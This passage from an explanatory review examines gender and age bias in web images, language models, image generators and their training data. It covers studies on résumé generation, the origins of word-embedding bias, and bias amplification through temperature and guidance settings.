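The celebrity figures use true ages, so the age gap in them can't be explained by make-up or filters making women look younger in photographs. A gap of 0.29 of an age band also remained when the researchers searched for "female doctor" and "male doctor" separately, and did the same for other categories, so the gap doesn't arise only because women and men turn up in different searches. In a set of YouTube videos from 2022, 33 per cent of the women counted as young, compared with 20 per cent of the men.

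Guilbeault and colleagues compared the Google pictures with the US census. The census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work. Occupations with a larger share of women do not have younger workers either; across 594 occupations in 2023, the correlation between that share and the median age was only −0.046. In the sales, production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year from 2019 to 2023, but Google's pictures showed men as older. The pictures also showed men as older in management, and in natural resources and construction, by a wider margin than in any of those years.

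The comparison is coarse because the census gave ages by gender for only five broad industries. The researchers matched 867 categories to these industries and averaged the pictures within each, so a rare occupation counted as much as a common one. Some of the gap could therefore come from the mix of jobs rather than from the pictures of any one job. But the mix is unlikely to explain why the age difference between women and men in the pictures was the reverse of the census difference in three of the five industries, each time in the same direction.

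The age gap is only weakly linked to an occupation's status and earnings, although the study's summary describes it as starkest for occupations where these are higher. A sample of 1,002 Americans rated the status of the 867 occupations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.08 with the tendency for men to look older. The correlation was 0.11 for earnings and for official measures of prestige, so each accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation between occupations. The pattern fits the idea that people imagine authority as an older man, but most of the age gap must have other causes.

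Guilbeault and colleagues found the same connection between gender and age in text, which they measured indirectly through nine language models. A language model represents words as lists of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The researchers wrote 50 sentences about men, such as "he is a boy", and 50 matching ones about women, and measured how close each of the 3,495 categories was to each set. They did the same for youth and age. In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, the more closely a category was associated with men, the more closely it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. "Chairman of the board" was among the oldest and most male categories, and "intern" and "secretary" were among the youngest and most female. The other models, from the early word2vec to GPT-4, showed the same pattern.

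This correlation compares roles with one another, not women and men in the same role, so its closest counterpart in the census is the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and its median age. That correlation is near zero, a striking contrast even though many of the categories are not occupations. In Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault argues that a pattern in text without pictures must be "woven into the fabric of how we categorize and interpret people".

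### Image searches and résumés

The *Nature* study includes an experiment on whether such pictures influence the people who search for them. In November 2023, 459 American adults each considered 22 occupations from a list of 54. One group searched Google Images for a picture of someone in each occupation, uploaded it, recorded the person's gender and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group made the same estimates after searching for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars.

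Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age as 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. This figure does not prove how much Google widens the perceived gap, although one expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) treats it as causal proof. The study randomly assigned who searched for occupations, but participants chose their own pictures, and someone who already imagined a job as young and female may have picked a picture to match.

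The control group provides a better estimate. Its members also said which gender they associated with each job, and already thought that people in "female" jobs were 2.15 years younger. Among those who had searched for pictures, the gap was 0.84 years wider. This still compares one group's beliefs with the other group's choice of pictures, but it suggests that searching strengthened an existing belief. The belief may affect hiring, because the more the control group associated a job with men, the older their ideal recruit was (a correlation of 0.58).

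Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write nearly 40,000 résumés in June 2024. Most were for applicants with one of 32 names, 16 female and 16 male, which the researchers had matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience. When the researchers gave no name and left the applicant's gender to the model, the male applicants were again older, by 1.3 years.

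They then asked the same model to score each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. Young women scored above young men, who scored lowest. Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may disadvantage young men too, but worry that an employer who followed such scores would hire women for junior jobs and men for senior ones.

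The differences in score were small. After the researchers adjusted for occupation and name, the predicted scores for women and men of all ages were between about 94 and 98. The older men's résumés also tended to list more experience, which an employer could reasonably reward, so the scores don't compare identical applicants. The clearer fault is in the writing stage, where the model gave women less experience solely because of their names.

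The résumés have the same slant as the source material, but this does not prove that the model learned it there. Guilbeault told Stanford that AI companies' secrecy about training makes it nearly impossible to trace the bias to a specific origin, although human writing is the likely source.

### Whether stereotypes record real differences

Some psychologists argue that common stereotypes are largely accurate, because beliefs that did not match what people see would not spread so widely. If so, source material full of stereotypes would mostly describe the world accurately, and a model trained on it would learn mostly accurate information.

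This view has good support on the share of women in each occupation, since the beliefs that Garnham and colleagues compared with official figures were usually close to them. The evidence on age goes against it. The census shows no general age difference between women and men, yet women are presented as younger in pictures and text, and people estimate them to be younger. Evidence that the view is right about who does a job should therefore not count as evidence that it is right about what those people are like.

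Some of the pictures may also be accurate about a narrower group than the workforce, such as film actors. If film studios prefer young actresses and older actors, the actresses in IMDb photographs really will be younger. A model trained on those photographs could still apply the same pattern to people outside film. Guilbeault and colleagues suspect that customs in the entertainment industry explain part of the celebrity gap, but not the gap in general text. Their comparison also covers only the United States, and the pictures could match another country's workforce better.

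Gendered job titles can make men seem far more common in a text than they are in the workforce. German has masculine and feminine forms of most job titles, and *(Weitergeleitet von Journalistin)* (2017) examined which form German Wikipedia used for 859 professions. Wikipedia favoured the masculine for 799 and the feminine for six. Even the feminine word for a nurse redirected readers to an article under the masculine word, although about 85 per cent of German nurses were women. The share of women in a profession did have some influence, with each additional percentage point raising the odds of a feminine title by 44 per cent.

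### Why people write "female doctor"

People tend to leave out what they expect others to assume. They call a yellow banana a "banana" but a blue one a "blue banana". Similarly, a writer who expects doctors to be men may write "doctor" for a man and "female doctor" for a woman. If most writers did this, explicit mentions of gender would overrepresent female doctors, and "doctor" on its own would mean a man.

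Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested whether writers mention gender more often for jobs dominated by one gender, as they should if they point out exceptions. The researchers used about 119 billion words from Reddit and 3 billion from English Wikipedia. For 37 occupations, they counted how often a word such as "male" or "female" came with the job title, and compared this with the occupation's gender imbalance in US labour statistics. They measured imbalance as 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the gender split. The measure is 0 for an evenly divided job, about 0.53 for one that is 90 per cent male or female, and 1 for one with a single gender. The correlation was only 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia.

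On Reddit, however, people mentioned gender more often the more women an occupation had, with a correlation of about 0.5. This held for "male nurse" as well as "female nurse". On Wikipedia the effect was very weak, perhaps because its style rules discourage unnecessary adjectives. Ju and colleagues connect the Reddit result with an old idea in psychology, that people treat men as the standard human being and think of gender as something women have. On this view, a job done mostly by women brings gender to mind, whoever is doing it. But the reason is often less innocent, since most of the Reddit comments they looked at about jobs such as nursing were derogatory or sexually explicit.

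The result doesn't rule out that writers mention gender mainly when it is unusual for the job. If 3 per cent of carpenters are women, and writers mark the gender of every woman but no men, only three mentions in 100 will include a gender, even though the job is very lopsided. A better test would check how often writers add "female" for women and "male" for men when describing doctors whose gender is known from other sources.

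### Who writes the sources

Wikipedia's editors are mostly men. In a worldwide survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, 80 per cent of editors identified as men, 14 per cent as women and 5 per cent as gender diverse, with more than one answer allowed. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) puts women at 16 to 18 per cent of editors in the United States. Bach's *Bridging the Online Gender Gap* gives an overall figure of 13 per cent for women.

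The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that only about 19 per cent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap* (2026) reports that Toksvig, a broadcaster, has called the encyclopedia "patronising and deeply biased" and criticised the make-up of its editors. In one well-known case, editors repeatedly rejected draft articles about the physicist Donna Strickland before she won a Nobel Prize. But editors can't be the whole explanation, because an encyclopedia covers people whom others have already written about, and for centuries women had little access to the positions that attract such attention. The share can also change, since on English Wikipedia it was 15.53 per cent at the first count, according to The Wikipedian's *The Top 10 Wikipedia Stories of 2024*.

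Reddit is much closer to balance, at least in the United States. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 27 per cent of men and 23 per cent of women said they used it. If the population had equal numbers of men and women, men would be about 54 per cent of its American users. However, the survey covers everyone who uses the site, and the gender split could be different among those who write most of the comments. Reddit users also influence training data through the links they post. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

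Guilbeault and colleagues ask whether having more men than women among such contributors causes some of the bias in AI systems, and suggest that a more equal mix might reduce it. They leave this to future research. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, some on text by women and others on text by men on the same subjects, and compare the results.

The nearest evidence comes from fiction and gives little reason to expect a large difference between how men and women describe people. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (2016) compared how male and female authors in an online writing community described their characters. Male authors assigned actions and adjectives to each gender in almost the same way as female authors did, with a correlation of 0.98. Both, for example, made male characters about twice as likely as female characters to punch someone. A statistical model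 that used the stereotypes in a story to predict the author's gender was right only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. If factual writing is similar, recruiting more women as editors would do little to change how Wikipedia describes people, though it could still change which people have an article.

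## How a model learns gender associations from its data

A language model learns gender associations because they help it predict text. Each time it predicts a word in pretraining, the training program calculates a penalty called the loss, which is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is larger when that probability is lower. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

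Suppose that the words "the nurse said that" occur 100 times in the training data, and that "she" follows 90 times and "he" 10 times. If the model gives "she" the probability q and "he" the rest, its average loss is

−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

A model that ignores the occupation and sets q at 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.33 at q = 0.9, then rises to 0.47 at q = 0.99 because each of the ten cases of "he" adds a large loss. Training therefore pushes the model away from an even split and towards the proportions in the data, whether those are accurate, out of date or insulting. In this simple case, it also pushes the model away from exaggerating them.

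Sentences seldom repeat word for word, so a model may have to predict the pronoun after a phrase that was not in its training data, such as "the nurse who came on shift at midnight said that". It can do so because it represents each word as a list of numbers and starts from the same numbers wherever the word occurs. What it learns about "nurse" in one sentence therefore affects its predictions in other sentences containing the word.

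### Association and totals in one prediction

How often "she" follows "nurse" depends on how strongly women are associated with nursing and how often women appear in the text overall. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the strength of the association. It is the logarithm of the ratio of how often two things occur together to how often they would by chance.

Suppose that in the earlier text, with 60,000 mentions of men and 40,000 of women, 170 of the women and 30 of the men are nurses. If gender and nursing were unrelated, 80 of the 200 nurses would be women and 120 would be men. The PMI of "nurse" is therefore log(170/80), or 0.75, with women and log(30/120), or −1.39, with men, a difference of 2.14.

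A model that matched these counts would give "she" odds of 170 to 30 for a nurse. The logarithm of those odds is 1.73, which is the sum of the association gap, 2.14, and a representation term, log(40,000/60,000), or −0.41. In this example, association has a much larger effect than representation, and the shortage of women slightly weakens the stereotype. If a developer balanced the totals by counting every woman 1.5 times, the representation term would become zero and the model would make 89 per cent of nurses women instead of 85. Engineers would also become a little less male, because balancing the totals raises the share of women in every occupation.

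Models associate gender with places as well as with occupations. In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 kinds of place. The models tended to give women the higher probability for kitchens, beauty salons and hospitals, and men the higher probability for garages, gyms and sports fields. The pattern was similar across models, with an average correlation above 0.6. Only Phi-3 associated private spaces as a whole with women, so most of the models seem to have learned associations with particular places rather than a general rule that women belong at home.

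Because the question was about what was likely, a model that answers "women" for a beauty salon may be right. Such an association also does not necessarily affect other tasks. In the stories about talking animals, for instance, a kitchen setting did not produce more female characters.

### Word embeddings

Researchers first studied this kind of learning in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent words. One method of making them, GloVe, works directly from counts. As Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, a program first counts how often each word i occurs near each other word j, which gives a number X for the pair. It then searches for vectors w and u, usually of 100 to 500 numbers each, that bring

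w(i) · u(j) + b(i) + c(j)

as close as possible to log X(i, j), with more weight on common pairs. The corrections b and c can absorb how common each word is. What remains for the vectors to represent is then roughly the PMI of the two words. If "nurse" occurs near "she" more often than the frequency of either word would predict, the vectors have to reflect it.

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the Implicit Association Test to these vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test replaces a person's reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word c, such as "algebra", the test takes the average cosine with a set A of male words ("he", "man", "brother") and subtracts the average cosine with a set B of female words ("she", "woman", "sister"):

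g(c) = mean cos(c, A) − mean cos(c, B)

It then compares two sets of target words, such as S for mathematics ("algebra", "geometry") and T for the arts ("poetry", "sculpture"):

effect size = [mean g(S) − mean g(T)] / standard deviation of g over S and T together

A positive result means that the mathematics words are closer to the male words than the arts words are. Embeddings trained on large public collections of text reproduced the human pattern. Female terms were closer to family and the arts than to careers and mathematics, and male terms showed the reverse pattern. This mattered at the time because companies already used embeddings widely, and nobody had written a stereotype into them.

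The effect size, which can't exceed 2, measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, not how far apart they are. If every mathematics word had a g of 0.02 and every arts word −0.02, the effect size would be close to the maximum even though the differences were tiny.

Brunet and colleagues also investigated which documents the bias came from. They defined a document's contribution as the bias of an embedding trained on the whole collection minus the bias of one trained without that document. Retraining once for every document would take far too long, so they developed an approximation. They tested it on Simple English Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, and its predictions were very accurate. Researchers can use this method to find the texts whose removal would reduce the bias most.

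### From captions to pictures

CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture. In training it receives a batch of pictures with their captions, and learns to give each picture a vector close to its own caption's vector and far from the others. If most pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, features of women's appearance help CLIP find the right caption, much as "nurse" helps a language model predict "she". Stable Diffusion, an image generator, learns to produce pictures that fit their captions, so it too does better in training if it draws a woman for "nurse".

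Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels for LAION-400M to measure how closely such models follow their data. They first used the labels for individual people to label whole images, ignoring anyone whose gender was unclear. An image counted as female if it showed at least one woman and no men, and as male if it showed at least one man and no women. They then took 2,617 words for kinds of people that each occurred at least 100 times in the captions. Most came from a list of social categories that Guilbeault and colleagues had used earlier, which includes words such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, Girrbach's team took the female and male images whose captions contained it and used the share that were female as their measure of bias in the data.

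For CLIP they used a relative of the embedding test, with pictures in place of gendered words:

d(c) = [mean cos(c, pictures of women) − mean cos(c, pictures of men)] / standard deviation of cos(c, all these pictures)

For each word, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion a prompt such as "A picture of a sailor" until they had 100 usable images or had made 500 attempts. A usable image showed exactly one person, whom another AI model could label as female or male. They did this with two versions of the generator and measured bias by the share of women in the images.

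Bias in the data and bias in the models were closely correlated. For CLIP, the correlation was 0.84 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M itself, and 0.75 and 0.80 with two other sets of pictures. For both versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.80. A straight-line fit therefore explained between 57 and 71 per cent of the variance in CLIP's bias and 63 to 64 per cent in Stable Diffusion's, which Girrbach and colleagues summarise as 60 to 70 per cent. Results were similar across 12 versions of CLIP. The fit was worse for a second list of words, which includes many adjectives that often occur in captions that don't involve people.

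Explained variance, written R², has a precise meaning that the summary can obscure:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors around the line) / (sum of squared errors around the average)

Someone who knew nothing about the data and was guessing the share of women in the generator's pictures for each word would do best to guess the average every time. Using the line instead reduces the total squared error by 64 per cent, to 0.36 of its former size. The typical error falls by only 40 per cent, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6.

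The figure describes differences between words, so it does not mean that the data cause 64 per cent of the bias in pictures of sailors. R² would also be just as high if, for every word, the share of women were 20 percentage points lower in Stable Diffusion's pictures than in the data. The result is therefore good evidence about associations but weak evidence about whether women are too rare in the output overall.

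This correlation is stronger evidence of cause and effect than most. Correlations often mislead because a third factor influences both sides, and the obvious candidate here is society, which shapes the pictures on the web and might shape the model too. But the versions of CLIP in this analysis started from random numbers and learned only from LAION-400M, and no rater judged their answers afterwards. It is hard to see how they could have picked up a gender association for sailors except from the captioned pictures.

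The evidence is weaker on which feature of the data matters. A word that often accompanies pictures of men also tends to appear near other words that do, such as "beard" or "captain", and a model could learn the association from those words. Girrbach and colleagues accept that such indirect links have an influence, and that testing how training methods affect the inheritance of bias would require training CLIP from scratch. Their counts are only approximate for Stable Diffusion, which learned from parts of a larger collection of the same kind. One of the AI models that helped label gender in the data also labelled the generator's pictures, so a shared error could raise the correlation slightly.

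### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo

A similar comparison is possible for text when a developer publishes all of a model's training data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of OLMo 3, and Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens it was trained on. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted words such as "she", "his" and "uncle" in the sentences that named the occupation.

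Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8 per cent. Most occupations had a smaller share of women in Dolma than in US labour statistics, so male jobs looked very male in the text, while jobs that women usually do came out close to even. Ordinary occupational stereotypes combined with a general shortage of women in the text would produce this pattern.

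The researchers then had the base model continue 23 openings for each occupation, for example "On a typical day, the plumber". They did the same, with different wording, for two later versions of the model, one trained on example answers only and the other on preference pairs as well. With four sampling settings and 50 responses each, this produced over three million texts. The researchers kept those that contained words for only one gender and calculated the share that were about women.

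The second column of the table shows how far Dolma is from an even split, in percentage points. Architecture and engineering leans male by 31, which means that about 81 per cent of the gendered words were male. The other columns show how far each model's share of women was above or below Dolma's.

| Sector | Dolma: distance from 50:50 (points) | Base model (points) | After example answers (points) | After preference training (points) |
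|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 37 | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | 27 | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Computing and mathematics | 32 | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Architecture and engineering | 31 | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social science | 24 | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 9 | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Cleaning | 2 | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
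| All 220 occupations | 25 | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The share of women in the base model's text correlated strongly with the share in its training data, Dolma, for every type of opening and every sampling setting, although it was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. Cleaning was the only sector in which women appeared more often in the model's text than in the data.

Further training changed the totals much more than the stereotypes. The final version wrote about women more often than men in most occupations, and its output was only moderately to weakly related to the pretraining data. But the increase was very uneven, at about 50 points in science and engineering and 10 or fewer in construction and repair, so women were still scarce in the manual jobs that Dolma associated with men.

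Thaler and colleagues point to the later training data as the likely reason. In the example answers, 39 per cent of the gendered words were female, a more balanced share than in Dolma. In the preference pairs, the preferred answers were less skewed towards men than the rejected ones (an average imbalance of 12.8 per cent against 20.4). Preference training pushes a model away from the rejected answers, so it can raise the share of women even when men predominate in the data. However, this part of the study did not isolate the effect of the data. The prompts also differed, because the base model could only continue sentences, whereas the later versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". This change of wording may explain some of the jump, although Gadhia and colleagues also found in OLMo 3 that each stage of post-training raised the odds of a female character.

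The counts are rough. For example, in "the doctor told her to rest", "her" counts as a female word for doctors even though it refers to the patient. Errors like this probably make the true associations look weaker than they are, since a patient's pronoun is little evidence of the doctor's gender.

### Changing the data and training again

Researchers need three things to change a model's training data and repeat the training with nothing else altered: the original text, the order in which the model processed it, and a copy of the model saved partway through. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of language models with all three.

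Researchers repeated the last 7 per cent of training for four models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, after changing the masculine pronouns in the data to feminine ones. On the WinoBias sentences about occupations, every model chose the stereotyped answer less often than before, and the largest came to favour the answer that contradicted the stereotype. Bias also fell on a second test, most clearly in the larger models, which had initially been more biased. The models' general command of language hardly changed.

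So the pronouns in the text affect the stereotypes, and a change late in training can partly undo what a model learned earlier. But the edit was crude, because it changed the overall number of references to women and men as well as the associations. It also worked in only one direction. Training on text that uses "she" everywhere could make a model less likely to call a carpenter "he", but would hardly make it less likely to call a nurse "she". The improvement therefore probably came from occupations associated with men.

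Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, edited training data more selectively, using the one-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. Each WinoBias sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and the model has to identify whom the pronoun refers to. The researchers chose pairs of sentences where a model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then found the training documents that mentioned those occupations and changed the stereotyped pronouns, replacing "he" with "she" for occupations associated with men in one experiment, and "she" with "he" for occupations associated with women in another.

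The edits affected between 4.5 and 12.1 per cent of the documents in the chosen stretch of training, but at most 0.7 per cent of the tokens. Repeated training on the same text produces slightly different models, because the processors share the work slightly differently each time. The researchers therefore ran each version three times and compared the results with models retrained on the unedited text. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences narrowed in both models and for both sets of occupations. The gap was wider in the smaller model and also narrowed more there.

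This is the best evidence that co-occurrence between occupations and pronouns causes some of the bias, since a small, specific edit reduced it in either direction. It doesn't establish how much of a finished model's bias comes from this source. The edits covered a short stretch early in pretraining, and the tests used between 18 and 91 sentence pairs. Nadkarni and colleagues note that a cause in their sense need not be the only one.

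In a parallel experiment on facts, the researchers replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models then got fewer of those facts right, but still scored at least 30 percentage points higher than they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half. The knowledge that remained after the first replacement could have come from earlier training, or from chains of documents that link the two words through a third. If gender associations form in the same way, a model could learn to associate engineers with men partly from texts that never mention an engineer and a pronoun together.

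Both of these experiments repeated only part of a training run. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) instead trained small models from the beginning. This took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with over 500 for BERT, a standard model of a similar type. Their training text included children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. Male words made up 2.07 per cent of the text and female words 1.03 per cent.

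In one experiment, researchers added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, which made the training text 59 per cent longer. Extra length could itself affect a model, so for comparison they trained another model on the original text plus an equal number of randomly chosen duplicates. The reversed copies clearly held back the growth of bias during training, while the random duplicates reduced it only slightly. Four runs with different random starting points gave consistent results. However, the bias score combined two general tests of stereotyping, so it doesn't measure the effect on gender bias alone.

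Adding a copy of each sentence with the genders swapped makes women as common as men both in the text overall and in each occupation, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. To test the effect of the overall number of women alone, a researcher would have to add texts about women that kept the existing mix of roles, with the same small proportion of engineers and large proportion of nurses. A model that matched the new counts would then write about more women in both jobs, but an even larger share of its nurses would be women, which would strengthen the stereotype.

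## Why outputs can be more stereotyped than the data

Pretraining pushes a model towards the proportions in its data and penalises exaggeration. If the model's outputs are still more stereotyped than the data, this is partly because of how software turns probabilities into a single answer, and partly because of which data researchers compare the answer with.

### More stereotyped than which baseline

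A claim of amplification means little until someone names the baseline. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure amplification with the formula

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the output and T is the percentage in the baseline. In their example, 10 per cent of the engineers that an image generator draws are women, compared with 25 per cent in the training pictures whose captions mention an engineer. Amplification is therefore 40 − 25, or 15 points. But among the training pictures whose captions don't mention gender, only 10 per cent show women, and against that baseline the amplification is zero.

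The formula does not distinguish between a male and a female majority. A generator trained on data with 20 per cent women that produced 80 per cent women would also score zero, so Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations in which the majority gender differed between the training data and the outputs.

Many studies use the labour force as the baseline instead. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial image generators with a tool made by the author's own company. In mostly male occupations, men were 93.0 per cent of the people in the pictures and 81.1 per cent of US workers. In mostly female occupations, men were 22.5 per cent of the people in the pictures and 17.0 per cent of workers. The paper describes both results as amplification, but on its own averages, the pictures of mostly female occupations were slightly closer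 to an even split than the workforce.

An average can hide such differences. Google's Imagen 4 Fast scored +0.60 per cent against US statistics and −2.00 per cent against global ones, so it appears to amplify stereotypes relative to the US baseline and reduce them relative to the global one. The US score is the average of a 22 per cent exaggeration in male occupations and a 21 per cent reduction in female ones. Whether the overall score is positive or negative means little, because each group had only 25 pictures and one more man or woman would move the score by about 6 points. Runway's Gen-4 drew the smallest share of men overall, 46.7 per cent, but had the highest amplification score. It drew men in 96 per cent of pictures of male occupations and 4 per cent of pictures of female ones.

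*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion with US workforce statistics and finds that the share of women in the pictures is, on average, 20 to 31 percentage points too low. It calls this shortfall an amplification gap, and the gap is widest in occupations associated with women. But if a job is 85 per cent female in the workforce and 45 per cent female in the pictures, the pictures are less stereotyped than the workforce. The measure therefore doesn't separate exaggerated stereotypes from a general shortage of women.

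The study's baseline for cleaners, 46 per cent women, combines janitors and building cleaners (about 29 per cent) with maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89 per cent). Women made up 8 to 20 per cent of the cleaners the generators produced. That is 9 to 21 percentage points below the figure for janitors and building cleaners, but 69 to 81 points below the figure for maids and housekeeping cleaners.

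Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to real-world baselines in *How I Met Your Bias*. Bianchi and colleagues compared generated images with real-world statistics and concluded that image generators amplify stereotypes. Such a comparison can't show whether a generator exaggerated its training data or copied data that were already more skewed than the world. Developers need to know which happened, because better data would fix the second problem but not necessarily the first.

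### Choosing the likelier answer

Suppose 70 per cent of the people in an occupation are men in the training data, and a model has learned this proportion exactly. Given no other information about a person, it assigns "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3. Software that always chooses the likelier word will write "he" every time, while software that chooses at random according to these probabilities will write "he" 70 per cent of the time.

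Temperature allows results in between. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

share of men = 0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the share stays at 70 per cent. At 0.5, it is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 60 per cent. The same model can therefore look faithful to its training data or heavily biased, depending on this one setting. The effect is less predictable in longer texts, where many words influence a character's gender. Temperature made little difference in the stories about talking animals, perhaps because most of the models already used "he" far more than "she".

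Developers have a good reason to choose the more likely answer. In this example, always guessing "he" is right 70 per cent of the time, whereas guessing in proportion is right only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. A developer who rewards accuracy therefore also rewards the most extreme output. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even the best possible classifier may give almost every example the same label if the data contain few clues to tell the examples apart. A 51 per cent majority in the data can therefore become nearly 100 per cent in the output.

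Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave an influential early demonstration of amplification. They trained a program to identify the activity in a photograph and who or what played each part in it. Women were 67 per cent of the people cooking in the training pictures, but 84 per cent in the program's descriptions of new ones. (The 33 and 68 per cent in the paper's summary are the gaps between women and men.)

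A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 67 per cent of the cooks pictured are women, and the program can tell a cook's gender in half the pictures and guesses "woman" in the rest. In 100 pictures, it will correctly label 33.5 women on average in the clear half and label all 50 cooks in the unclear half as women. It therefore labels 83.5 per cent of the cooks as women, almost exactly what the researchers found, although they did not show that their program worked this way.

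Cooking was an unusually strong case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 points, and slightly fewer than half the activities showed any. The average was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender appeared in more than 70 per cent of the training pictures. Zhao and colleagues then required the program's answers as a whole to stay close to the gender ratios in the training data, which cut average amplification by 40.5 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. They did not retrain the program, so a good part of the amplification must have come from how it selected its answers.

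*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that bias amplification in image classifiers varied with the size of the model and the amount of training data. As the training set shrank, amplification first rose, then fell when the set became very small. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the study found amplification mainly where a person's group was easier to recognise than the category the model had to predict. For example, a model that can tell women from men more easily than nurses from surgeons may use gender to guess the job.

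### Pronouns and the labour force

Language models can make the same kind of one-sided choice. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun asked four models from 2023 about sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". Either person could have been late, but the models pointed this out only 5 per cent of the time. When the pronoun was "she", they were 6.8 times more likely to choose the occupation associated with women. When it was "he", they were 3.4 times more likely to choose the one associated with men. The models gave the same answer in all three attempts about 90 per cent of the time, as one would expect if they usually chose the likelier answer.

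The researchers compared these choices with US labour statistics. With "she", the models chose women's occupations more often, and men's occupations less often, than expected from the share of women in each occupation. The researchers found no similar pattern with "he".

The comparison is inexact because the models were choosing between two jobs. Suppose that 90 per cent of nurses and 40 per cent of doctors are women, and that each person in the sentence is equally likely to be late. Someone who used these figures perfectly would take "she" to be the nurse 69 per cent of the time, or 90 / (90 + 40), and the doctor 31 per cent of the time. That 31 per cent is below women's 40 per cent share of doctors, so choosing male-dominated occupations less often than their share of women isn't in itself evidence of amplification. Choosing female-dominated occupations more often than their share of women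 is better evidence, because someone using the figures perfectly would choose the nurse 69 per cent of the time, well below 90.

### Guidance in image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion have a setting that works rather like temperature. They start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains, and the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt influences each step. A higher scale produces pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less. In theory, the generator produces a picture x for a prompt y with a probability proportional to

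p(x) × p(y | x)^w

where p(x) is the probability of the picture without a prompt, p(y | x) measures how well the prompt fits it, and w is the guidance scale. Raising w has an effect similar to lowering the temperature, because it magnifies small differences in fit.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, tested 25 occupations with four prompts each. Raising the guidance scale in FLUX.2, a recent image generator, increased the majority gender's share in 96.2 per cent of cases for occupations that are mostly male in the US workforce, but in only 39.6 per cent for mostly female ones. The difference was much smaller in Stable Diffusion 3 (75.0 against 70.8 per cent).

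The researchers trace the asymmetry to the generators' unprompted pictures, which show women more often than men. Suppose that 60 per cent of unprompted pictures show women, and that the word "accountant" fits pictures of men 1.5 times as well as pictures of women. At w = 1, the odds of a man to a woman are 40 × 1.5 to 60, which is even. At w = 2, they are 40 × 1.5² to 60, so 60 per cent of the accountants are men. A generator can therefore produce too many men when given a prompt even if it produces too many women without one. The asymmetry shrank when the researchers reduced the unprompted lean towards women, which supports their explanation.

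Roos and colleagues found that other settings, such as the amount of fresh noise added during generation, can also raise or lower bias in a trained model.

### Captions that mention gender

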